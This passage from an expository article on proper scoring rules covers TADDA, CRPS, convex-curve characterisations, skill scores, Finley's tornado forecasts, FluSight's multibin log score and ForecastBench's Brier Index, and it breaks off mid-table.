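The penalty applies only if the forecast and the outcome are on opposite sides of a band from −0.048 to 0.048, or a change of about 5% in either direction. It equals the distance from the forecast to the nearest edge of the band. If the forecast is a rise of 0.5 and the outcome is a fall of 0.5, the score is 1 plus a penalty of 0.452. A forecast of no change scores 0.5 for the same outcome and never receives the penalty.

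In the country-level forecasts, no team beat a model that always predicted no change. The independent scoring committee decided that TADDA would favour models close to a constant forecast, so it ranked accuracy by squared error instead. In their evaluation, the organisers agreed that TADDA "appears to overly favor the simple no-change model".

Bracher, Rüter and colleagues (2023), in *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions*, worked out the best report under TADDA. If neither a rise nor a fall beyond the band has a probability above 50%, the best report is the median, which lies inside the band. If the probability of a rise beyond the band is slightly above 50%, the best report is exactly 0.048. A higher report is best only if that probability passes a threshold between one half and two thirds, and even then the best report is usually closer to zero than the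 median is. The same applies to falls.

They illustrated this with a forecaster who knows the true distribution and is 62% sure of a rise beyond the band.

| Report | Expected absolute error | Expected TADDA |
|---|---|---|
| Mean: 0.167 | 0.195 | 0.219 |
| Median: 0.120 | **0.192** | 0.207 |
| Best report under TADDA: 0.060 | 0.198 | **0.200** |
| No change: 0 | 0.216 | 0.216 |

Under plain absolute error, the forecast of no change scores worst of the four. The penalty for the wrong direction doesn't affect its score but worsens the other three enough to put it ahead of the mean. The penalty was meant to reward the right direction, but it helped the one forecast that has no direction. Most of the teams had designed their models for squared error, so their forecasts were close to means.

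Bracher and colleagues then returned to the country-level test period, in which 72% of the actual changes were zero. They built a simple model that treated the last nine monthly death counts as equally likely to recur, and used it to make two sets of forecasts, one suited to squared error and one to TADDA.

| Forecast | Squared error | TADDA |
|---|---|---|
| Simple model, means | 0.575 | 0.382 |
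| Simple model, best reports under TADDA | 0.662 | **0.363** |
| Combined ViEWS forecast | **0.559** | 0.385 |
| No change | 0.800 | 0.374 |

The reports designed for TADDA beat the no-change forecast at every lead time, though 79% of them were also zero. Some versions of the model that used fewer past months slightly beat it even with means as the reports. The no-change forecast could therefore be beaten, contrary to the committee's fear, but the easiest way to do so was to predict very little change.

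ViEWS announced both squared error and TADDA, which reward different forecasts, but each team could submit only one number per case. Some of this trouble could have been avoided by following Gneiting's advice, which Bracher and colleagues repeat, to announce either one score or one feature of the distribution to forecast. They also credit this advice to Kolassa's *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure* (2020). They suggest asking separately for the probability of a rise and scoring it with the Brier score.

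### When the median is what the user needs

Absolute error is a sound score if the evaluator has asked for medians and the user needs them. Someone who loses the same amount for every minute early and every minute late should plan around the median journey time. The median is also hardly moved by one absurdly large possibility. If the shop manager's readers know that the forecasts are medians, a forecast of 0 is honest and correct. When a belief is symmetric with a single peak, the mean, median and mode are the same anyway.

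The shop probably needs something else, because running out of stock and having leftovers rarely cost the same. If each missing unit costs nine times as much as each leftover unit, the best amount to stock is the 90% quantile, the level that sales have a 90% chance of not exceeding. The quantile score rewards reporting this number. For a quantile at level $\alpha$, the penalty is $\alpha$ for every unit by which the forecast is too low and $1-\alpha$ for every unit by which it is too high. At a level of 50%, this is half the absolute error. At 90%, the manager's possible forecasts of 0, 5 and 20 have expected penalties of 4.5, 3.0 and 1.5, so the constant forecast of 0, which was best under absolute error, is now the worst of the three.

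### Scoring the whole distribution

An evaluator who has many users with different needs can ask for the whole distribution. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, then turns the quantity into a series of yes-or-no questions. For each threshold $x$, it takes the forecast probability $F(x)$ that the outcome will be no higher than $x$, calculates the Brier score, and adds up the results over all thresholds:

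$$\text{CRPS}(F,y) = \int \big(F(x)-\mathbf 1\{y\le x\}\big)^2\,dx,$$

where $\mathbf 1\{y\le x\}$ is 1 if the outcome $y$ is no higher than $x$ and 0 otherwise. Averaging the quantile score over all levels from 0 to 1 and doubling it gives the same number. Waghmare and Ziegel note that the CRPS is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean, and that meteorologists use it more than any other score for numerical quantities.

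If the forecast is a single number, $F(x)$ jumps from 0 to 1 at that number. It is wrong by 1 at every threshold between the forecast and the outcome and correct everywhere else, so the CRPS equals the absolute error. Gneiting and Raftery point out that we can therefore directly compare single numbers with whole distributions, in the same units as the outcome.

| Forecast | Sales of 0 | Sales of 5 | Sales of 20 | Expected CRPS |
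|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 5 | 20 | 5.0 |
| Always 5 | 5 | 0 | 15 | 6.0 |
| The manager's full distribution | 1.4 | 2.4 | 11.4 | **3.6** |

Always forecasting 0 still scores better on days when nothing sells, but it scores worse by a larger margin on other days, so the manager now has a reason to report the chance of selling 20 units.

ViEWS made this change in its next competition, described in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025). It asked its thirteen teams to forecast a whole distribution for the number of deaths, with the CRPS as the main score. The number of deaths was zero in 87% of the monthly country data and 99% of the data for small grid squares. The organisers included a benchmark that always forecast zero deaths, and its average CRPS at country level was 56.84 from 2018 to 2023. The CRPS of a single-number forecast is its absolute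 error, so that figure is also the average number of deaths per country per month.

The honest forecast's advantage under the CRPS may still be tiny. Suppose a peaceful country has a 1% chance of a month with 120 deaths and otherwise will have none. Forecasting those probabilities has an expected CRPS of 1.188, compared with 1.2 for forecasting zero deaths with certainty. An evaluator would need very many such cases to tell that difference from luck. Under the log score, a single month with 120 deaths would give the forecast of certain zero an infinite penalty. Hegre and colleagues use a modified log score as a secondary measure, grouping death counts into ranges and adding a small amount to each range to keep the penalty finite.

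## Which scores are proper, and why those?

The Brier, log and spherical scores look quite different on paper, but one recipe produces all three, along with every other proper score for a yes-or-no event. Draw a convex curve $G$ over the probabilities from 0 to 1, meaning a curve that never bends downwards, and write $G'(f)$ for its slope at $f$. The score, as a credit, is

$$S(f,o) = G(f) + G'(f)\,(o-f).$$

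Every convex curve gives a proper score, and every proper score comes from a convex curve. The score is strictly proper exactly when the curve has no straight stretches. (The theorem excludes infinite scores, except minus infinity for giving 0% to what happened.)

McCarthy found a general result of this kind in 1956, for any finite number of outcomes. Savage developed it in 1971, though he called his formula "figurative". Gneiting and Raftery gave a rigorous version that covers almost any kind of outcome, with a one-paragraph proof.

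### The proof by tangent lines

Suppose a forecaster believes $p$ and reports $f$. Averaging over the two outcomes replaces $o$ with $p$, so the expected credit is $G(f)+G'(f)(p-f)$. This is the height at $p$ of the tangent to the curve at $f$. A convex curve never lies below its tangents, so this height is at most $G(p)$. An honest forecaster gets exactly $G(p)$, because the tangent at $p$ meets the curve there, so no other report has a higher expected credit.

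Conversely, every proper credit comes from a convex function $G$. For a fixed report $f$, the expected credit, $p\,S(f,1)+(1-p)\,S(f,0)$, is a straight line in $p$, so each report has its own line. Since honesty is always best under a proper credit, the honest forecaster's expected credit at $p$, which we call $G(p)$, is the height of the highest line there. The maximum of a collection of straight lines is always convex, so $G$ is convex. The line for report $f$ meets $G$ at $p=f$ and never rises above it, so it is a tangent. Its heights at $p=1$ and $p=0$ are the two credits in the formula.

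The curve $G$ is therefore just the expected credit of an honest forecaster. For the Brier score with its sign changed, that is $G(p)=-p(1-p)=p^2-p$, with slope $2p-1$. Putting this into the formula recovers the score:

$$S(f,1) = f^2-f+(2f-1)(1-f) = -(1-f)^2,$$
$$S(f,0) = f^2-f-(2f-1)f = -f^2.$$

For the log score, $G(p)=p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)$, and the slope is $\ln p-\ln(1-p)$. If the event happens, the formula gives

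$$f\ln f+(1-f)\ln(1-f)+(1-f)\big(\ln f-\ln(1-f)\big)=\ln f,$$

and the same steps give $\ln(1-f)$ if it doesn't. The spherical score comes from $G(p)=\sqrt{p^2+(1-p)^2}$.

The right-or-wrong score, written as a credit, comes from a V-shaped curve, the larger of $p$ and $1-p$. Every report above 50% has the same tangent, the right arm of the V, so these reports all get the same score for a given outcome. With three or more outcomes, the curve becomes a surface over all possible lists of probabilities, and planes replace the tangent lines.

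### Where absolute error breaks the rule

An honest forecaster's expected absolute error is $2p(1-p)$, the same as under Brier's original score, which runs from 0 to 2. If the sign is flipped so that higher is better, both give the convex curve $-2p(1-p)$. Honest forecasters' expected scores alone therefore can't show that absolute error is improper.

Under absolute error, the line for a report $f$ has slope $2f-1$, but the curve's slope at $f$ is $4f-2$, which is twice as steep. The line therefore crosses the curve at $p=f$ instead of being tangent to it. It crosses again at $p=0.5$ and lies above the curve in between. So for any belief between 50% and 90%, reporting 90% has a better expected score than reporting the belief itself.

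The highest lines are the ones for reports of 0% and 100%, and their top edge is a V. The right-or-wrong score has the same curve, up to a constant, which explains why the "properization" of absolute error produced that score.

Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, connect absolute error to the hinge loss, the penalty used to train classifiers called support vector machines. They think these classifiers may be the only ones that truly skip estimating probabilities and aim directly at the yes-or-no answer. That is a reasonable goal for a classifier, but it makes the penalty a poor measure of stated probabilities.

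### What misreporting costs

Under a proper score, the gap between the curve and the tangent is the credit a forecaster expects to lose by believing $p$ and reporting $f$:

$$D(p,f) = G(p)-G(f)-G'(f)(p-f).$$

Mathematicians call this a Bregman divergence. For the Brier score it is $(p-f)^2$, the extra term in the expected penalty when the report differs from the belief. For the log score it is

$$p\ln\frac{p}{f}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-f},$$

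the Kullback–Leibler divergence of information theory. The table shows the expected loss for a forecaster who believes 70%. Each score has its own units, so only comparisons within a column mean anything.

| Report | Brier | Log | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.040 | 0.082 | 0.054 |
| 70% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.040 | 0.154 | 0.033 |
| 100% | 0.090 | infinite | 0.062 |

The log score penalizes exaggerating by 20 points nearly twice as much as understating by 20 points, while the spherical score penalizes exaggerating less than understating.

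An evaluator might want a forecaster who believes 70% but reports 90% to be penalized as much as one who believes 90% but reports 70%, and likewise for every other pair. Gneiting and Raftery credit Savage with showing that the penalty must then be a multiple of the squared difference between belief and report. For yes-or-no events, only the Brier score and rescaled versions of it meet this condition.

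### Calibration, resolution and uncertainty

The same algebra splits the average Brier score of a real record into parts. Sort the events into groups with the same stated probability. Let group $k$ contain a share $w_k$ of the events, with forecast $f_k$ and observed frequency $\bar o_k$. Its average Brier score is $\bar o_k(1-\bar o_k)+(f_k-\bar o_k)^2$, which is the formula for the expected score with the observed frequency in place of the belief. Averaged over the groups, $\bar o_k(1-\bar o_k)$ equals $\bar o(1-\bar o)$ minus the spread of the group frequencies around the base rate $\bar o$. The whole score is therefore

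$$\sum_k w_k(f_k-\bar o_k)^2 \;-\; \sum_k w_k(\bar o_k-\bar o)^2 \;+\; \bar o(1-\bar o).$$

These terms are miscalibration, resolution and uncertainty, the same parts as in Cleo's score in the ten-day rain record. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, so a forecaster can't change it. This is a good reason not to compare Brier scores from places with different base rates, such as a desert and a rainy coast.

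Foster and Hart (2025), in *Proper Calibeating*, prove a similar split for every proper score, with the Bregman divergence in place of squared distance. The relative sizes of the parts can differ a lot between scores. Cleo's overconfidence cancels just over half of her gain from resolution under the Brier score, but about three quarters of it under the log score.

They also show that if a forecaster's miscalibration under the Brier score shrinks towards zero, it also shrinks towards zero under every bounded proper score. But a forecaster who is better at separating events under the Brier score may not be better under another proper score.

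Splitting a real record also requires care, because forecasts often take so many different values that few events share a group. Evaluators then have to merge groups, and how they do so can change the result. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* avoids this by merging neighbouring forecasts only where needed so that the observed frequency never falls as the forecast rises.

### Proper scores as averages over decisions

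Suppose a farmer has to decide whether to cover a crop against frost. Covering it on a frost-free night costs $\theta$, and leaving it uncovered on a frosty night costs $1-\theta$, in units that make the two costs add up to 1. If the probability of frost is $p$, the expected cost is $(1-p)\theta$ with the cover and $p(1-\theta)$ without it, so the farmer should cover the crop whenever $p$ is above $\theta$.

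The farmer's loss from following a forecast $f$ is itself a scoring rule:

$$L_\theta(f,o)=\begin{cases}\theta & \text{if } f>\theta \text{ and } o=0,\\ 1-\theta & \text{if } f\le\theta \text{ and } o=1,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This score is proper because a true probability leads to the best decision, but it isn't strictly proper because the farmer's decision depends only on which side of $\theta$ the forecast is on.

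Mark Schervish proved in 1989 that, under mild technical conditions, every proper penalty for a yes-or-no event is a weighted average of such losses over all the thresholds, apart from constants that don't affect the best report:

$$\int_0^1 L_\theta(f,o)\,w(\theta)\,d\theta, \qquad w(\theta)=G''(\theta).$$

The weight $w(\theta)$ is the curvature of $G$, the rate at which its slope changes. For the Brier score it is 2 at every threshold, so the integral is $\int_0^f 2\theta\,d\theta=f^2$ if there is no frost and $\int_f^1 2(1-\theta)\,d\theta=(1-f)^2$ if there is.

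*A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) interprets this as economic regret averaged across users. An evaluator who knows which thresholds matter can choose the weights first and derive the proper score from them.

The thresholds also explain why it is wrong for absolute error to move in equal steps, rising as much when the event doesn't happen as it falls when the event does. Raising a forecast from 70% to 71% changes decisions only for users whose thresholds lie in between. Each loses about 0.7 if the event doesn't happen and saves about 0.3 if it does. Any proper score must therefore raise the penalty in the first case and lower it in the second in a ratio of about 7 to 3, and the two changes should be equal only at 50%.

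### How two calibrated forecasters can swap places

If a forecaster always states the correct probability, no one has a better expected score under any proper rule. When neither of two forecasters does this, different proper scores can still rank them differently, and Waghmare and Ziegel point out that even unlimited data won't remove the difference.

Foster and Hart give an example of two perfectly calibrated forecasters, here called Eve and Finn, who forecast the same ten events, five of which happen. Eve says 80% for five events, four of which happen, and 20% for the other five, one of which happens. Finn says 100% for two events that happen, 0% for two that don't, and 50% for the other six, three of which happen.

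| Forecaster | Brier penalty | Spherical penalty | Loss at a 10% threshold | Loss at a 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eve | 0.160 | **0.1754** | 0.05 | **0.10** |
| Finn | **0.150** | 0.1757 | **0.03** | 0.15 |

(The spherical penalty is one minus the spherical credit, and the Brier scores are half of Foster and Hart's figures because they count both outcomes.)

Eve's forecasts are better for users with thresholds between one third and two thirds, and Finn's are better for everyone else. Finn wins under the Brier score, but Eve wins narrowly under the spherical score because it gives more weight to the middle thresholds. Which of them is the better forecaster therefore depends on what the forecasts are for.

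A graph of a forecaster's average loss at each threshold makes such cases easy to spot. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) named it the Murphy diagram, after Allan Murphy. If one forecaster's curve is never higher than another's, that forecaster does at least as well under every proper score. If the curves cross, the ranking may depend on the choice of score.

*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* found crossing curves in day-ahead solar flare forecasts for 2016 and 2017. The Brier score was 0.184 for the Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts and 0.193 for Trinity College Dublin's. The Dublin forecasts had better resolution (0.052 against 0.035) but more miscalibration (0.034 against 0.007). They were more useful at thresholds up to about 30%, and the Korean forecasts were more useful above 50%.

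The log score reversed the ranking, with a penalty of 0.587 for Dublin and infinity for the Korean agency. At least one Korean forecast must have assigned zero probability to what happened, so the reversal reflects how the log score treats certainty more than the quality of the agency's typical forecasts. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's forecasts had the lowest Brier and log scores of the four compared, and they were better than the Korean ones for any intended use.

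### Which probabilities matter most

The table compares proper scores by the weight each gives to low thresholds, relative to its weight at 50%.

| Score | Weight at threshold θ | At 10% | At 1% | Worst penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spherical | $(\theta^2+(1-\theta)^2)^{-3/2}$ | 0.48 | 0.36 | finite |
| Brier | 2 | 1 | 1 | finite |
| Log | $1/(\theta(1-\theta))$ | 2.8 | 25 | infinite |
| Boosting | proportional to $(\theta(1-\theta))^{-3/2}$ | 4.6 | 127 | infinite |

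Buja and colleagues derived the boosting score from the penalty that boosting minimizes. Boosting is a method that combines many weak classifiers into a strong one. A forecast of $f$ receives a penalty of $\sqrt{(1-f)/f}$ if the event happens and $\sqrt{f/(1-f)}$ if it doesn't. The boosting score puts even more weight on probabilities near 0 and 1 than the log score does, and Buja and colleagues suspect that boosting succeeds in spite of this penalty.

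They also describe a family of scores with weights $\theta^{\alpha-1}(1-\theta)^{\beta-1}$, the shape of a beta distribution. Setting both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 1 gives a multiple of the Brier score, setting both to 0 gives the log score, and setting both to −½ gives the boosting score. The penalties are bounded if both parameters are positive.

Unequal parameters suit users for whom one kind of mistake is worse than the other. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=3$, the largest penalty is 0.25 for a missed event but only 0.083 for a false alarm, and forecasters still minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe. Buja and colleagues recommend concentrating the weight around the threshold that matters for a decision, which they expect to help most with simple models that can't fit the probabilities well everywhere. Researchers who use proper scores to reward language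 models during training have to make a similar choice.

Whether the log score's infinite penalty is a fault depends on how seriously one takes a claim of impossibility. The economist Reinhard Selten thought it unacceptable that giving zero probability to an extremely improbable event should be "an unforgivable sin". One could reply that a forecaster who isn't certain can say 0.1% instead, which works for careful people but less well for software that rounds small probabilities to zero.

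The main theoretical argument for the log score concerns events with more than two outcomes. Under mild conditions, the log score is essentially the only proper score that depends only on the probability given to what happened. Suppose two forecasters each give 40% to the winner of a three-way race. One gives the losers 30% each, and the other gives them 60% and 0%. Both get the same log score, but the second gets a worse Brier score, summed over the candidates (0.72 versus 0.54). The statistician José Bernardo argued that only the probability given to the truth should count when judging a scientist's final conclusions. Gneiting and Raftery call this debatable, since atmospheric scientists often want credit for probability placed near the outcome.

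### Which proper score makes forecasters work hardest?

So far the forecaster's belief has been fixed, but in practice it takes work to improve a belief. *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2021) models this with a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An expert must forecast one flip and can first make practice flips at a fixed cost each. After $n$ practice flips with $k$ heads, the expert believes the chance of heads is $(k+1)/(n+2)$.

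Another flip moves this belief slightly up or down. Because the honest expected credit $G$ is convex, the possible gain outweighs the possible loss, and the difference grows with the curvature. After $n$ flips, the value of one more is roughly proportional to $p(1-p)G''(p)/n^2$, and the expert stops when that value falls below the cost of a flip. Under the right-or-wrong score, $G$ has no curvature except at 50%, so an expert whose belief is safely on one side of 50% has no reason to continue.

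To compare scores fairly, Neyman and colleagues rescaled them so that a perfectly informed expert earns the same average amount under each, and a forecast of 50% earns nothing. They proved that when flips are cheap, the average distance between the forecast and the coin's true chance of heads is proportional to

$$\int_0^1\left(\frac{x(1-x)}{G''(x)}\right)^{1/4}dx.$$

This index is 0.255 for the boosting score, 0.260 for the log score, 0.279 for the Brier score and 0.296 for the spherical score. The lowest possible value is 0.253. Errors are therefore only about 7% larger under the Brier score than under the log score. With any of these scores, halving the error requires a sixteenfold cut in the cost of a flip.

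The ranking of the scores changes if large errors matter much more than small ones. The log score is nearly optimal for minimising the fourth power of the error, the Brier score for about the sixteenth power, and the spherical score for still higher powers.

The theorem covers the limit as the cost of a flip approaches zero, though simulations gave similar results at higher costs. The coin model is harder to apply to real questions, most of which don't have chances spread evenly from 0 to 1. An expert in this model also never reports exactly 0% or 100%, so the log score's infinite penalty never applies.

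### Changing a score without spoiling it

A proper score stays proper when a constant is added or when it is multiplied by a positive number, because neither changes which report has the best expected score. It also stays proper when the added amount depends only on the outcome, and the sum of two proper scores is proper. Scaling does affect effort, however, because an expert who is paid twice as much per point has more reason to do another practice flip.

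Multiplying a proper score by an amount that depends on the outcome can make it improper. Suppose an evaluator thinks missed events are worse than false alarms and triples the Brier penalty whenever the event happens. Someone who believes $p$ now does best by reporting $3p/(1+2p)$, so a belief of 50% leads to a report of 75%. Scores from the beta family with unequal parameters can give missed events more weight and still be proper.

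Skill scores can cause the same problem less visibly. A Brier skill score is one minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to that of a reference forecast, such as the base rate. On a single day with a reference forecast of 30% for rain, the forecaster's Brier score is divided by 0.49 if it rains and by 0.09 if it stays dry, so an error of the same size counts more than five times as much on a dry day. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% expects a skill score of −0.76 from reporting 70% and 0 from reporting 30%, which is the best possible report.

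Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. They cite Murphy's 1973 result that the benefit of misreporting forecasts under the Brier skill score becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. This result applies when the evaluator divides one average score by another. If the evaluator instead calculates a ratio for each day and averages the ratios, the problem remains however long the record is.

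Applying a nonlinear transformation to each individual score usually makes it improper too. For example, the exponential of the log score is $e^{\ln f}=f$, which is the improper linear score. But taking the exponential of each forecaster's *average* log score doesn't change how forecasters rank, and neither does taking the square root of their average Brier scores.

Capping the log score's penalty keeps it from being infinite but makes the score improper. If no penalty can exceed the one for forecasting 5% when the event happens, someone who believes 10% expects a score of −0.30 from reporting 0% and −0.33 from reporting 10%. It is safer to cap the forecasts, treating anything below 5% as 5% and anything above 95% as 95% whatever the outcome. The score then remains proper, though forecasts of 1% and 4% get the same score.

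### How to check a new score

We can use the definition of a proper score to test a score by fixing a belief, calculating the expected score for every possible report, and checking whether the best report matches the belief. Buja and colleagues graph these expected scores, with one curve for each of several beliefs from 5% to 95%.

As an example, take the penalties $|f-o|^a$ for different powers $a$. The table shows the expected penalty for a forecaster who believes 70%.

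| Report | Power 1 | Power 1.5 | Power 2 | Power 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.354 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| 60% | 0.460 | 0.317 | 0.220 | **0.110** |
| 70% | 0.420 | 0.291 | **0.210** | 0.122 |
| 80% | 0.380 | **0.277** | 0.220 | 0.159 |
| 90% | 0.340 | 0.278 | 0.250 | 0.219 |
| 100% | **0.300** | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |

Only the squared penalty passes the test. With a power of 1.5, a forecaster who believes 70% does best by exaggerating to about 84%, while a power of 3 rewards reports that are closer to 50% than the forecaster's belief. Both would pass if the test used only a belief of 50%, because each penalty treats the two outcomes symmetrically. The test therefore needs several beliefs, including some close to 0% and 100%.

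A score is improper if honest forecasting fails to minimize the expected penalty at even one belief, so checking a few beliefs can't prove that it is proper. The test for a smooth penalty is that, at every forecast $f$ between 0 and 1, a small increase in $f$ lowers the penalty if the event happens and raises it if it doesn't, in the ratio $1-f$ to $f$.

Some scores have no formula to differentiate, such as when a program marks written answers. The test can still be run by simulation. The tester chooses a belief, draws many outcomes from it, has the program mark each candidate report against all of them, and compares the reports' average scores.

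## Where have improper scores misled real forecast evaluations?

The best-known case dates from the spring of 1884, before the Brier score existed, when John Park Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast whether tornadoes would occur in districts east of the Rocky Mountains. Meteorologists still use his results as a textbook example.

| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Finley said "tornado" | 28 | 72 |
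| Finley said "no tornado" | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley was right on 2,708 of 2,803 occasions, or 96.6%. Later that year, the geologist Grove Karl Gilbert pointed out that someone who always said "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time.

The percentage of correct forecasts is the right-or-wrong score, which is proper but not strictly proper. Finley couldn't have improved it by lying about which outcome he thought more likely, but it rewards only naming the more likely outcome. Tornadoes followed 28% of his warnings and 0.9% of his forecasts of no tornado, so he was good at identifying dangerous days. But his warnings lowered his score overall because fewer than half of them were correct.

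If Finley had stated those two frequencies as probabilities, his Brier score would have been 0.0153, better than 0.0179 for always stating the base rate and 0.0182 for always saying 0%. This comparison slightly favors him, since he couldn't have known the frequencies in advance. Under absolute error, always saying 0% would again have beaten him, with 0.018 against his 0.031.

### Skill scores and how to hedge them

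Gilbert and others responded with scores that give no credit for always saying "no tornado". Gilbert divided the number of correct warnings by the number of occasions when a tornado was either forecast or observed. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce took the share of tornadoes that Finley had warned of and subtracted the share of tornado-free occasions that had a false alarm. A later score, named after Paul Heidke, takes the number of correct forecasts beyond what chance would produce with the same number of warnings, and divides it by the largest possible improvement over chance. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between two raters, has the same formula.

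The last column of the table shows how these scores would change if Finley had also warned on 300 of the occasions when he said "no tornado", assuming that 15 of those 300 had tornadoes.

| Score | Finley | Always "no tornado" | Finley with 300 extra warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage correct | 96.6% | **98.2%** | 87.0% |
| Gilbert | **0.23** | 0 | 0.11 |
| Peirce | 0.52 | 0 | **0.71** |
| Heidke | **0.36** | 0 | 0.16 |

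Although 95% of the extra warnings are false alarms, they raise Peirce's score considerably. Each correctly forecast tornado adds 1/51 to the score, and each false alarm subtracts only 1/2,752. A warning therefore raises the expected score whenever the chance of a tornado is above 1.8%, the base rate. Charles Doswell and colleagues cautioned in 1990 that forecasters can easily hedge the score for rare events by issuing too many warnings.

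A threshold of 1.8% would be right if missing a tornado were 54 times as bad as a false alarm, which isn't absurd. But that ratio comes from how rare tornadoes are, not from asking the people who would have to take shelter how bad each error is. Peirce also proposed a separate formula that accounts for the consequences directly, using the profit from a correct warning and the loss from a false one.

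On Finley's record, one more warning raises Gilbert's or Heidke's score only if the chance of a tornado is above about 19%. This threshold is higher for forecasters with better records, so two forecasters with different records who agree on the chance of a tornado tomorrow may need to issue different forecasts to maximize their scores.

Murphy showed that the Brier skill score has a similar weakness over short records. The inventors of skill scores wanted all constant guesses to get the same expected score, so that none could look skilful. But under a strictly proper score, a constant guess equal to the base rate must have a better expected score than any other constant guess. Ian Jolliffe and David Stephenson later showed that no adjustment can fully combine equal scores for constant guesses with strict propriety for probability forecasts. An evaluator can still show the score of the best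 constant guess next to the forecaster's, which would have exposed the problem with Finley's 96.6%.

### An influenza contest that gave credit for near misses

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs a forecasting contest called FluSight. In its earlier seasons, teams submitted weekly forecasts of the share of outpatient visits due to flu-like illness one to four weeks ahead, the week the season would start, the week it would peak and the height of the peak. They gave a probability to each possible week for the timing forecasts, and to each band 0.1 percentage points wide for the others.

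The contest used a variant called the multibin log score, which is the logarithm of the total probability given to the correct answer and its neighbours. Neighbours were answers within one week for timing and within five bands for the level of illness. The organisers wanted to measure "accuracy of practical significance", since it hardly matters to a health department whether the peak comes in week 4 or week 5. Counting neighbours also made the score less sensitive to later corrections of the data.

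*An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score* (Bracher, 2019) shows what a forecaster should report under this score. The three examples below are forecasts of the peak week.

| Belief | Best report | Expected score if honest | Expected score of best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks 3, 4 and 5 equally likely | Week 4: 100% | −0.27 | **0** |
| Week 4: 33%; weeks 2, 3, 5 and 6: 17% each | Weeks 3 and 5: 50% each | −0.64 | **−0.46** |
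| Week 2: 60%; week 3: 20%; weeks 4 to 6: 20% in total | Week 3: 91%; week 5: 9% | −0.42 | **−0.26** |

In the first example, a report of week 4 gets full marks whichever of the three weeks is the peak. In the second, the forecaster does best to give no probability to the week they consider most likely, because weeks 3 and 5 both cover it. In the third, a forecaster who thinks the peak will probably come in week 2 does best to claim to be almost certain of week 3.

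All three follow from one identity. Replace each probability in a forecast with the average of itself and its neighbours, and call the result the blurred forecast. If the score counts $d$ neighbours on each side, then, apart from details at the ends of the scale,

$$\text{multibin score} = \text{log score of the blurred forecast} + \ln(2d+1).$$

The added constant doesn't affect which report is best. The log score is strictly proper, so forecasters want the *blurred* forecast to match their belief. They should therefore submit a forecast sharper than their belief, since scoring will blur it.

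Bracher then applied this to real forecasts by a team from Los Alamos National Laboratory for the 2016/17 season. Treating each submitted forecast as the team's true belief, he computed the report with the highest expected score and scored it against what happened. The average score improved for all seven targets. For the level of illness one week ahead, it rose from −0.30 to −0.19, equivalent to raising the typical probability in the credited range from 74% to 83%. The other targets gained between 0.03 and 0.07. The altered forecasts contained no new information about influenza, and those of illness levels had gaps between spikes of probability, which would have made them hard for a health official to use.

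Bracher strongly doubted that any team had gamed the score on purpose, but pointed out that it could happen by accident. Forecasters often try several versions of a model on past seasons and keep the one with the best score. If the score rewards overconfidence, this tends to select an overconfident model.

In *Reply to Bracher*, organisers and participants Reich, Osthus and colleagues (2019) agreed that the score was improper but defended the value of a measure that public health officials could interpret.

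The contest changed its rule anyway. *Fast and accurate influenza forecasting in the United States with Inferno* describes a log score that, from the 2019/20 season onwards, counted only the probability assigned to the correct band or week. *Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data for small geographic units* attributes the change to Bracher's letter and the reply.

The new rule still replaced any log score below −10 with −10, which makes the score improper, as Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021) note in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*. With 131 bands, a forecaster can expect to gain at most about 0.006 by exploiting this, far less than the gains Bracher found under the multibin score.

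When FluSight switched to forecasting hospital admissions, it also changed the format. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024) reports that contestants in both seasons were judged mainly by the weighted interval score. This score is an average of quantile scores. It is proper, approximates the CRPS and gives some credit for near misses, because it penalises probability close to the outcome less than probability far away. The organisers could therefore have used a proper score and still had much of what they wanted from the neighbouring bands.

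### A more readable Brier score

ForecastBench is a public benchmark that compares AI systems with people at forecasting real events. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, ranked forecasters by their Brier scores, but found that few readers could tell what a Brier score of 0.086 meant. In early 2026 it made a new number, the Brier Index, its main measure. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define it as

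$$\text{Brier Index} = \left(1-\sqrt{\text{average Brier score}}\right)\times 100\%.$$

A perfect forecaster gets an index of 100%, and one who always says 50% gets 50%. At the time, superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in earlier tournaments, had a Brier score of 0.086 and an index of 70.6%. The best AI systems had 0.103 and 67.9%.

The announcement said the index was strictly proper because it always ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score. Two readers, Ege Erdil and Jérémy Andréoletti, objected. In an addendum dated 5 March 2026, Kučinskas and colleagues agreed that the claim was mistaken and withdrew it.

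The simplest counterexample is a contest with a single question. The square root of one squared error is the absolute error, so the index becomes the linear score, and a forecaster who believes the probability is 70% gets the best expected score by reporting 100%.

The incentive to exaggerate shrinks quickly as the number of questions grows. Exaggerating makes the total score more variable. Some extra variability can be worthwhile because the square root makes a lucky result improve the index by more than an equally unlucky one worsens it. Over many questions, luck averages out and there is less to gain. The table shows the best report on every question for someone who believes each of several independent events has a 70% chance, and how much that report adds to the expected index.

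| Number of questions | Best report | Gain over honesty, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 12.0 |
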